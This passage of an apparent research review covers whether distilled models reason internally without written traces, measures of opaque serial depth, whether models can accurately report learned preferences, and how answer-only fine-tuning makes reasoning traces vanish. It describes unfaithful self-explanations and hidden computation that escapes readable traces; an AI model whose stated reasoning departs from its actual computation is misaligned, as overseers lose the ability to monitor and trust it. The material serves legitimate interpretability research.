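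The network may fail because it stores the facts in the wrong order. If it looks up birthplaces in an early layer and spouses in a later one, it identifies Russ's spouse, Hay, too late to look up Hay's birthplace. Balesni and colleagues forced Llama to store the marriages in its earlier layers and the birthplaces in later ones, but this didn't help. Adding a training target that rewarded a middle layer for representing the spouse didn't help either.

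The result changed when one of the facts was real. For example, the researchers trained Llama only on the fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Llama could recall about 65% of the real facts and answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing any steps. No training text linked the fictional person to the creator, so this is strong evidence that Llama performed two steps internally. Llama also did better than chance when two invented facts appeared in the same training document, but that is weaker evidence because it could have learned to associate the name in the question directly with the answer.

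In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such uneven results. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on two groups of invented facts. They trained it on every fact individually, but on questions combining two facts only when both came from group 1. The network first memorised those questions. After much longer training, it could also answer new combinations of group 1 facts, and later still, questions that started with a fact from group 2 and ended with one from group 1. It never learned to answer questions that ended with a fact from group 2.

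Using the logit lens, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the linking entity (Hay, in the earlier example) had appeared by the fifth layer. They then replaced its activations with those for the same entity from an unrelated fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the answer usually stayed correct, and it did so more often as accuracy on new questions rose. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the network was relying on those activations. It had moved from storing an entity separately for each fact to a common representation that it could use in new combinations.

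The failures come from the upper layers. When the network is given a fact on its own, its lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. But a combined question requires the upper layers to look up the second fact, which they were never trained to do with facts from group 2. The researchers fixed the problem with a looped network, which runs the same four layers twice, so any fact the layers can look up on the first pass is also available on the second. This network could answer all the kinds of combined question. The same explanation would also fit the results of Balesni and colleagues, if Llama's earlier training had used the real facts as second steps.

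An experiment's results can also depend on how long the model is trained. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, put the facts in the prompt along with distracting ones. A three-layer transformer guessed at random for a long time and then suddenly reached 100% accuracy. Researchers who stopped training early would have concluded that the network couldn't do the task.

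Large models probably use a mixture of methods to answer two-step questions. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which Jack Lindsey and others found both real two-step circuits and shortcuts for the same kind of question. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), it is still unclear whether models generally recall one fact after another or encode the combined relation directly.

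### How long the hidden chain can be

Recent models are much better at answering multi-step questions immediately than those Balesni and colleagues tested. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, and so counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without it showing in the response, which would inflate its scores.

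Gemini's scores include a gain from filler text. When the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, its accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. The filler contains no information about the problem, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute. The gain must come from parallel computation rather than a longer chain, because the filler doesn't add any layers.

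Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure the limit on such a chain, based on a definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of dependent computations that does not pass through something readable, such as a written token. The number of layers sets this limit in an ordinary transformer, but looped networks can raise it. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a LessWrong post, reports a large improvement on newly written multi-step questions and suggests looping as a possible cause. A second pass would give the network another chance to retrieve facts stored in early layers. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence.

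Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long people need for tasks that a model can complete 50% of the time without written reasoning. A summary from MATS, a research training programme, puts this at just over three minutes for GPT-5.5 and says it has doubled roughly every year for six years. But most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning. A student model trained only on answers can therefore do some calculation internally, and more if it starts from a recent model, but it still can't solve long problems in which each step depends on the one before.

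### The teacher's mechanism and the teacher's style

A student that computes something internally may not compute what its teacher does. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) compared a student and its teacher on a task where a model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. Earlier research had identified a circuit for this task, a small set of attention components that accounts for most of a model's performance. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, scored 85%, and 81% with all attention components outside the circuit disabled.

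Ordinary training on the teacher's outputs raised a 3-billion-parameter student's score from 72% to 78%. But the student's version of the circuit alone improved only from 70% to 71%, so most of the gain seems to have come from other parts of the network. Wadhwa and colleagues then trained the student's circuit to produce activations with a similar structure to the teacher's, and the scores rose to 82% for the whole model and 79% for the circuit. When they matched the components at random, the whole model's score fell to 63%. Training can therefore transfer a teacher's mechanism, but this requires access to the teacher's activations, which a company that hides its reasoning traces does not provide.

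Training on written reasoning changes a student's weights in a distinctive way. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained small students on full solutions from teachers that ranged from long reasoning to short answers. They stored each student's changes in a small add-on to its weights, with 16 main directions of change per layer. Students of the long-reasoning teachers shared about five to eight of these directions. Removing the shared directions reduced words such as "wait" and "recheck" to between 0.2% and 10% of their earlier rate, and the students wrote short, complete solutions.

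The evidence links the shared directions to the students' style, not to their reasoning ability. Adding them at double strength to a student that gave short answers made it write "wait" and "recheck" early on, but it rarely finished a solution. None of the edits raised average accuracy above that of the untrained students, so a student can evidently pick up the manner of a reasoning trace without getting better at the problems. In several teacher-student pairs, removing random directions of similar size had nearly the same effect as removing the shared ones.

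## Whether a model can state the rule it learned from another's choices

A model trained only on another system's choices can learn the rule behind them without learning to describe it, because the loss doesn't reward a correct description. Some models can describe the rule anyway. Researchers disagree about whether the description comes from the mechanism that makes the choices or was learned separately from the same training data.

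### Functions, cities and coins

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the outputs of 19 simple functions, such as x + 14. Each function had a meaningless name of six random letters, and a typical training example gave one input and its output. The researchers then asked the model to define each function in Python, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. It could define most of the simple functions and, in a further test, functions with unusual constants, such as x + 883. It struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition.

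A model might write "x + 14" regardless of its training data. To account for this, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the model gave the same definition when they asked about the other functions. The model was much more likely to give a definition when they used the name of the function it described.

In another task, the model learned the distances between an unknown "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 km away. It named the unknown city correctly 56% of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. In a third task, the model was trained on single flips of biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance with 90% confidence. Based on the probabilities they gave to the two biases, 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models could be classified correctly, though their answers were not very accurate in absolute terms.

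GPT-3.5 did worse when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than when it was trained on them. This suggests that the model works out the hidden value during training rather than reconstructing it from remembered examples when asked. Having a name for the hidden value also seems to help. When the training data mixed the outputs of two unnamed functions, the model identified the pair more often than chance, but not reliably.

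A correct definition describes the function's outputs, but not how the network computes them.

### Preferences that common sense can't supply

Tests of learned tendencies give a similar result. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky decisions, then asked them to describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the models answered "Risk-seeking", although the training data had only shown the behaviour. But a two-word answer is a coarse test of whether a model can describe what it learned.

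Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers instead. They invented 100 agents, each of whom makes one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differ in the same five attributes, and each agent has a weight wᵢ between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The agent picks the option with the higher score,

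w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where xᵢ is the value of an attribute on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −40 for floor area and 90 for ceiling height. Condo A is ahead in floor area by half the scale, which costs it 20 points, and condo B is ahead in ceiling height by a quarter of the scale, which earns it 22.5. If the condos are otherwise the same, Macbeth chooses B.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all. The agents' weights never appeared in the data. Each model then made 50 new choices on behalf of each agent, and the researchers used logistic regression, a standard way to fit weights to yes-or-no decisions, to estimate the weights behind those choices. Finally, they gave each model ten more pairs of options per agent and asked it to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

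| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the model's choices and the agent's true weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model reported and those behind its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reports from a model that had not seen the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports about other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights had to be random because a model can already predict much of what people like. If Macbeth had preferred high ceilings and quiet streets, a model could have reported this without learning anything from his choices. With random weights, he is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Fine-tuning did not instil the weights perfectly, so the trained models may have kept some of their original preferences and reported those. The near-zero correlations for the untrained models, in the third row, show that this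 explains little of the result.

The model also had to report its weights in a separate context, where it couldn't see its own choices. Otherwise it could have inferred the weights from those choices, as the researchers did with their regression, and an outside observer could have done just as well.

A correlation of 0.54 is real but modest, since it means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. For the last row of the table, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the agents and tested them on the other half. This raised the correlations to nearly 0.8, the highest found for people describing their own choices.

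The same training improved reports about 100 new agents whose choices the models had never seen. The models relied on their own ideas of what each agent would want, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because these preferences were not random, so general knowledge could have shaped both the choices and the reports.

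### Carrying the one

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths inside the network. One estimates the rough size of the sum, while the other works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they produce 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

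Anthropic suggests that the model learned the explanation and the calculation separately. Nearly all written explanations of addition involve carrying, so a model that learns to predict such text learns to explain addition that way. Nobody writes down how a transformer adds in a single pass, so the model had to develop its own method for getting the right digits. The loss doesn't require the explanation to match that method. The explanation is sound arithmetic, but it is unfaithful in the same way as Student C's "7 times 13".

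This is one example from one model, and Anthropic's method captures only part of the computation even on short prompts. However, other models also use unusual methods of addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other language models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating the helix.

The addition case doesn't contradict the results on preferences, because the two questions differ. Human text contains a ready-made explanation of addition but none of Macbeth's random tastes. The weights also summarise the choices themselves, so a badly wrong weight would predict wrong choices. A correct sum doesn't show which method the model used, because carrying the one and Claude's two parallel paths both give 95, just as procedures L and R gave the same parities. A student could therefore be right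 about its teacher's preferences and still describe a textbook method that neither of them followed. A reasoning trace is a claim about steps, so it is more like the explanation of the sum than the list of weights.

### Self-knowledge or a by-product of training

A model may report the weights accurately without relying on the mechanism that makes its choices. Training on Macbeth's choices could change one part of the network that chooses condos and another that answers questions about Macbeth's taste. Both would be right because they were trained on the same data. If someone altered only the first part, the choices would change but the report would not. Betley and colleagues raised this possibility about their own results. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett named it "causal bypassing" in a 2025 post, *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge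 that they did not test whether their models were introspecting.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard. They require that a report draw on internal states that an observer could not infer from the input, and that the model represent those states as its own instead of just using them. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls for the first requirement, but note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from observing a decision as it happens.

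Some other apparent successes failed when tested. In one earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations, but Singh and colleagues matched that performance with a simple classifier that saw only the input words. In another, models seemed to notice when researchers tampered with their activations, but four open models often gave the same response when the prompt was odd and their activations were untouched.

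To find out why a student made a choice, it is enough that its report would change whenever the mechanism behind the choice changed, even if the report doesn't meet the full standard. Work by Wang and colleagues, which Lindsey also describes, offers some evidence that reports can do this. They made a model risk-seeking using only a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the network's activations, and the model still described itself correctly. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the self-description is partly introspective. But a vector that represents risk could make both the risky option and the word "risk" more likely, without the report depending on the choice.

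### When the report catches up with the choices

The most direct test so far is a replication on open-weight models. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on 100 characters with random preferences. All five learned to choose well, and the preference weights behind their choices correlated with the true ones at around 0.9. Only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preference weights accurately. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers can't fully explain.

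Accurate reports also developed later than accurate choices. Early in training, the choices of a tuned version of the 32-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. After about three times as much training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. In the Gemma-4 family, too, only the larger of two models gave accurate reports. That family showed no such delay, as reports either improved along with choices or stayed poor.

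The difference seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. Atkinson and colleagues disabled the trained changes layer by layer and found that the newer version of the model relied on layers about five or six earlier than the older version did. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model that normally gives poor reports, allowing changes only in the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became much more accurate. When they allowed changes only in later layers, the reports stayed poor. Poor reports may arise much as failures of two-step recall do, because the layers that put a preference into words come before the layers that store it.

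To test for a shared cause, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, each pair on the choices of one new character. Both add-ons in a pair chose well, but only one gave accurate reports. The researchers estimated how much each component contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means the patterns are the same, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate add-ons and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The researchers also kept only the components that mattered most for one task and tested them on the other. To recover a given share of the effect, the accurate add-ons needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many components as the inaccurate ones.

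This is good evidence that accurate reports can share a mechanism with the choices they describe, even though nobody trained the model to make reports. But it isn't enough to verify any particular report, because the two groups overlap. Some accurate add-ons had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest these may be accurate through a separate mechanism. The rule was also very simple, with five weights and no intermediate steps.

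### Training a model to describe itself

If models don't describe themselves well, developers can train them on correct descriptions, as Plunkett and colleagues did. But the model may learn to predict the right description without using the internal state it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report internal values, such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on new text. The researchers then replaced the value with a random one while the network was running. For neurons in late layers, at words before the end of the text, the reports were no better than chance, because the models had learned to predict the value from other information.

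They removed most of the problem by making such replacements during training and rewarding the model for reporting the replaced value. This also made reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, but the skill did not carry over to neurons or layers outside the training data. Plunkett and colleagues did not intervene on the preferences in this way, so part of the gain in the last row of the table could come from a bypass.

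*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took its correct descriptions from interpretability experiments. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to predict how its output would change if researchers patched its activations. Its predictions exactly matched the result 5% of the time without training and 64% after training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, reached 54%. In another task, Qwen had to predict how removing a hint from a question would change its answer. Training raised its score from 9% to 83%, and Llama scored 58% when predicting Qwen's changes.

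Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, but their results on a third task suggest that an explainer's similarity to the model it explains matters more than whether the two are the same model. When models had to describe what particular directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations represent, the older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B, with scores of 77.0 and 76.2. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 if the researchers first aligned its activations with those of the smaller model. Training also changes the explainer but not the model it explains, so a model trained to explain itself is strictly describing the version that existed before that training.

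Skill at one kind of self-description may not extend to others. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, showed that a model can learn to predict properties of its own responses better than another model trained on the same data can predict them. A model could do this by working out its response internally and reading off the property, without knowing why it would respond that way. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) repeated this kind of training with newer models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting its own responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its score for describing its general dispositions rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

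## What answer-only fine-tuning does to accuracy and to written reasoning

A developer who fine-tunes a reasoning model on another system's responses usually has no reasoning traces for them. The model already writes a trace before it answers, but every new example shows an answer without one. Training on these examples can improve the model's accuracy while making its written reasoning disappear.

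### Reasoning-trace collapse

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each training target was a final response made up of an explanation followed by the answer. The researchers tested the models throughout training on 256 chemistry questions, 256 GSM8K problems and 256 coding problems.

Reasoning models put special markers before and after the reasoning trace, so a program can check whether a trace is present. Twist and colleagues call a trace valid if it is complete, is not empty and can be separated from the answer. An empty trace has nothing between the markers, a missing trace has no markers, and a truncated trace starts but doesn't finish. The table shows each model before and after training with its default data format.

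| Model | Chemistry accuracy | Valid traces, chemistry | GSM8K accuracy | Valid traces, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9% → 54.1% | 73.0% → 0% | 95.3% → 79.5% | 98.4% → 60.2% |
| Nemotron-7B | 34.0% → 53.5% | 73.0% → 0% | 94.5% → 92.4% | 100% → 99.4% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 32.4% → 54.5% | 57.4% → 0.2% | 85.9% → 69.9% | 93.8% → 58.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23.8% → 19.9% | 83.6% → 59.2% | 96.5% → 41.4% | 99.6% → 44.9% |

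Three of the models lost almost all their valid traces on chemistry while their accuracy rose above 50%. Qwen's valid traces fell to about 10% after 400 of the 2,000 training steps and to zero by step 700. A developer who checked only the chemistry scores would have seen a successful training run. Some of Qwen's accuracy gain came from finishing its responses. Before training, 27% of its chemistry traces never ended, and it was 39.6% accurate on the rest.

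On GSM8K, Qwen was still 98% accurate when it wrote a valid trace. Twist and colleagues take this pattern as the sign of collapse, in which a model reasons as well as before but less often. Their figures also suggest that Qwen lost accuracy through truncated responses, which never reach a usable answer. The share of these responses rose from under 2% to 18%, enough to explain the whole drop. Another 22% of responses had empty traces, and about 93% of those must have been correct to give the overall score of 79.5%. These may have been the easier problems, but skipping the trace evidently did little to reduce Qwen's accuracy on them. Qwen may have put its working in the response instead, as happened in the chemistry examples.

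Olmo's much larger loss on GSM8K also came from truncation. Nearly all of its truncated responses there stopped well short of the length limit, and Twist and colleagues can't fully explain why.

The collapse also occurs in other subjects and in a larger model. Qwen3-14B lost its chemistry traces in the same way, and Qwen3-8B, when trained on mathematics or code, tended to lose the most traces in the subject it trained on. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse but also made the models learn less chemistry. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a similar problem in a method where one model acts as both teacher and student.

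### How the loss rewards an absent trace

Let e be an empty trace, which is an opening marker followed at once by a closing one. If the training data puts e before the response y, the loss for a question x is

L = −log p(e | x) − log p(y | x, e).

The second term teaches the model chemistry. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to close its trace immediately, so every example rewards an empty trace. If the developer leaves out the markers, the target begins with the first word of the response, so training rewards the model for responding without a trace. On chemistry, Qwen and Nemotron always reproduced the format they had seen, with empty traces after training with markers and no traces after training without them.

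The format mattered more in other cases. Llama-R1 wrote a valid trace for 71% of chemistry questions when the training data included empty trace markers, but for almost none when it didn't. On GSM8K, Olmo wrote valid traces for 80% of problems with the markers and 45% without, while Qwen wrote them for 60% with the markers and 96% without. Qwen's software inserts an empty trace by default, and the other three models' software does not. The default format was therefore the more damaging one for Qwen, Olmo and Llama-R1.

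The fix is to keep the empty trace in the text but leave out the first term of the loss, which directly rewards the model for writing an empty trace. The model still learns the response. With this change, Qwen wrote valid traces for 81% of chemistry questions and nearly all GSM8K problems. But its chemistry accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 54.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, because 18% of its traces were truncated.

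Twist and colleagues also tried adding reasoning traces to the training data, which GPT-5 mini wrote after being given each question and its target response. After training on these traces, Qwen wrote a valid trace for 99% of chemistry questions, with 50.8% accuracy. But the added traces made Olmo worse. Only 22% of its GSM8K traces were valid, about half as many as with no repair.

### What students learn from bare answers

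The chemistry responses included explanations. Bare answers are much poorer training data, at least for mathematics. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) studied how a company could rewrite its traces so that student models learn little from them. They also tested whether a student's developer could get around this by discarding the traces and training only on the final answers.

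| Student | GSM8K, original traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, original traces | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

Training on bare answers was even less effective than training on most of the rewritten traces. But the comparison leaves out the students' scores before training, so it doesn't show whether they learned nothing from the answers or got worse at what they could already do.

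A larger experiment shows how much the results depend on the subject. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct responses from the teacher Qwen3.5-397B and trained students on different versions of them. In one version, another model condensed each reasoning trace to its essential steps, about 9% of the original length on average. In another, they cut off the original trace at the length of the condensed one. The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B, trained through a small add-on to its weights.

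| Text before the answer in training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 91.1% |
| Start of the native trace | 61.2% | 93.8% |
| Condensed trace | 88.9% | 93.2% |
| Full native trace | 94.3% | 94.5% |

The science questions were multiple choice, and a model can often answer such questions by recalling a fact in a single pass. Mathematics more often needs a chain of intermediate results. Students trained on bare answers typically wrote only two to four tokens, too few to work through a problem. Griot and colleagues tested each student in the format it had trained on, so the score of 31.9% mostly reflects what the network could calculate internally. The student might still have solved more problems if prompted to write out the steps.

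Some of the weakest results came from training runs that went wrong. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of using an add-on, the same student's overall accuracy after training on bare answers fell from 78% to 55%, and nearly every response ran until it hit the length limit. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 59% to 18%. Griot and colleagues suggest that these models may need a different training setup to learn to answer directly. Their results are therefore good evidence that bare answers teach mathematics poorly, but not a reliable measure of the best a student could do with them.

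### Final responses teach more

Other researchers have had much better results without native traces. In *Leveraging Reasoning Model Answers to Enhance Non-Reasoning Model Capability*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 1.3 million prompts from public datasets. The model scored 83.7% on GSM8K and 34.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when trained on the datasets' original responses. It scored 92.2% and 40.3% when trained on DeepSeek-R1's final responses instead. Adding summaries of R1's traces raised the GPQA score to 47.7% but lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 76.9% to 61.2%.

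These gains may have little to do with R1's hidden reasoning. Wang and colleagues also trained the student on responses from DeepSeek-V3, which they used as a non-reasoning model, and the student scored 90.2% on GSM8K and 47.9% on GPQA. The student may have benefited mainly from clearer and more accurate solutions than those in the public datasets. The experiment also had no student trained on R1's full traces, so it can't show how much the final responses left out.

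Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Internalization Fails*, looked for a shorter substitute for native traces on competition mathematics by training Qwen2.5-7B on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Of the shortened targets they tried, the text that the teacher wrote after its trace gave the best balance of accuracy and length, and it did better than generic summaries of the same length. Gradually removing the trace during training, which worked well for multiplication, helped little on these longer and more varied problems. When the researchers cut off the traces of students trained in the ordinary way at test time, the students wrote more text afterwards, which suggests that they were moving some of the working there.

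Most of the apparent conflict with Ma and colleagues comes from the difference between bare answers and final responses. Comparing the studies provides only weak evidence for this, because their students and tests differ. The condensed traces in *Compress-Distill* provide better evidence, since the teacher, student and questions stayed the same. Like a final response, a condensed trace gives the main steps without the false starts, and training on these traces raised the mathematics score from 32% to 89%. They are an imperfect substitute for final responses, because the model that wrote them could read the native traces. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found a similar pattern. Accuracy stayed within 90% of the original over a wide range of compression, then fell sharply, and mathematics was more sensitive to compression than general tasks.

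Training on final responses is still less effective than training on native traces, as the MATH500 scores from Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov showed. This is possibly because a polished solution leaves out the teacher's doubts and checks. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that training a model to express less uncertainty could make it worse at unfamiliar problems, even when the training responses were correct.

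In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) trained students on full sequences of prompt, trace and response, but varied which parts counted towards the loss. On problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, students scored lowest when only the response counted, even though the responses averaged several hundred tokens. The experiment doesn't measure how well training on final responses alone works, although this result seems to be stronger evidence against it. The students still read the teacher's trace during training, so they learned to write a response after a good trace. In the test, they had to write their own trace without having been trained to do so. A student that sees only final responses learns to solve the problem within the response.

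### Traces that survive fine-tuning

A model that still writes traces after fine-tuning may not be using them to reach its answers. Twist and colleagues define a valid trace only by its form, and they say a valid trace may be unfaithful, incorrect or useless. After the repair, Llama-R1 wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K problem, but its accuracy was 71.7%, down from 85.9% before fine-tuning.

The repair gives some reason for caution because its loss includes −log p(y | x, e), which rewards the right response after an empty trace. This strengthens the model's ability to answer directly from the question, even though it still writes a trace. On the chemistry questions, the repaired Qwen was 52.5% accurate when it wrote a valid trace, and the version that had stopped writing traces was 54.1% accurate. These results are consistent with the repaired model answering directly, but the comparison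 is only suggestive because the 52.5% figure leaves out questions on which the trace was truncated.

Twist and colleagues also used GPT-5 mini to check the steps in 100 of Qwen's valid GSM8K traces from before ordinary fine-tuning and 100 from after. It marked 94% of the earlier traces and 92% of the later ones correct, so the surviving traces had not noticeably deteriorated. But this check only tests whether the steps are valid, and Student C's "7 times 13" would also pass it.

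## How a model can learn its own reasoning from correct answers

Fine-tuning on answers alone can teach a reasoning model to skip its trace. With the same questions and answers, a developer can instead have the model write a trace before each answer, then train it on the traces that led to correct answers. The model supplies all the reasoning, and the known answers only determine which attempts it learns from.

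### A sum over unseen traces

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the unseen trace as a latent variable. If x is the question, y the correct answer and z a trace, the model's chance of answering correctly is a sum over every trace it could write:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z).

Here p(z | x) is the probability that the model writes the trace, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that it then gives the correct answer. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise log p(y | x). It follows the gradient, written ∇, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest.

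The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. Applying this rule to the whole sum, and then to each term in it, gives

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x, y) [∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z)],

where, by Bayes' rule,

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) p(y | x, z) / p(y | x).

This last quantity is the posterior, the probability of a trace given both the question and the correct answer. It is high for traces the model already tends to write and that usually lead to the correct answer. The first term in the brackets makes those traces more likely, and the second makes the correct answer more likely after them. Phan and colleagues take the answer from the end of the trace, so every trace is either right or wrong. The second term then disappears, and the gradient is an average over the correct traces.

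The formula doesn't check whether the steps are valid. It also treats y as correct, so if a teacher's answer is wrong, training favours traces that reach it.

### Two updates by hand

Suppose a model faces a question with four options. With probability 0.2 it writes a derivation, which leads to the correct answer 90% of the time. Otherwise it writes a few vague sentences and guesses, and is correct 25% of the time. An exact update replaces the probability of each kind of trace with its posterior probability given a correct answer, and doesn't change the success rates. Real training moves the probabilities in this direction in small steps.

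| Trace | Probability before | Success rate | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Guess | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The products add up to 0.38, the model's overall accuracy. The first update raises the derivation's probability to 0.18/0.38 = 0.47, and the second raises it to 0.76. Each update multiplies the derivation's odds by 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, and the two together raise the model's accuracy from 38% to 75%. Nobody showed the model a derivation, but it had to be able to write one already, because these updates would have left a probability of zero unchanged.

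Suppose the guess is replaced with a shortcut, such as a clue in how the options are worded, that gives the correct answer 95% of the time. The products become 0.18 and 0.76, and the derivation's probability falls to 0.19 after one update and 0.13 after ten. The derivation is the sounder method, but it becomes less likely because its slips make it reach the correct answer less often than the shortcut does. The objective favors whatever predicts the answers, whether or not it is sound.

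*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes this procedure as expectation-maximization, a classic method for incomplete data. The method estimates the posterior over traces with the current model, fits the model to that estimate, and repeats. The first step is difficult because a model can write far more traces than anyone could list. The methods below differ mainly in how they find good traces.

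### Sampling, filtering and retrying

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Eric Zelikman and others introduced in 2022, is the simplest of these methods. The model attempts every training question, and the program keeps the reasoning traces that end in the correct answer. Where the model fails, the program gives it the answer and prompts it for a trace that leads there. The model then trains on both sets of traces as if it had written them all from the questions alone, and the cycle repeats.

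If every trace is either right or wrong, the filtered attempts are exact samples from the posterior. The retries aren't, because they are answer-conditioned traces, which the model writes after seeing the answer and might never have written from the question alone.

Phan and colleagues identified two other weaknesses in STaR. It takes only the model's most likely trace for each question and trains on a fixed set of traces for many steps, so the model can memorise them and produce the same ones in the next cycle. STaR also tends not to find valid traces for hard questions. On GSM8K, it had none for about 20% of the training questions.

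The TRICE method stores one reasoning trace for each question. The first trace may come from a prompt that reveals the answer. At every step, the model writes a new trace from the question alone, and the program replaces the stored trace if the new one is correct. The model then trains on the stored traces. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from a distribution by making repeated random changes to a current sample. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, its stored trace changes about once in 20 steps, but the hard question stays in training because the model keeps using the old trace in between. An optional correction also makes incorrect traces less likely.

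Phan and colleagues compared these methods on Google's PaLM 2-M. They trained only a set of numbers placed before each question and left the model's weights unchanged.

| Training method | 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no trace | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Sampling and filtering only | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE with correction | 72.8% | 74.7% |

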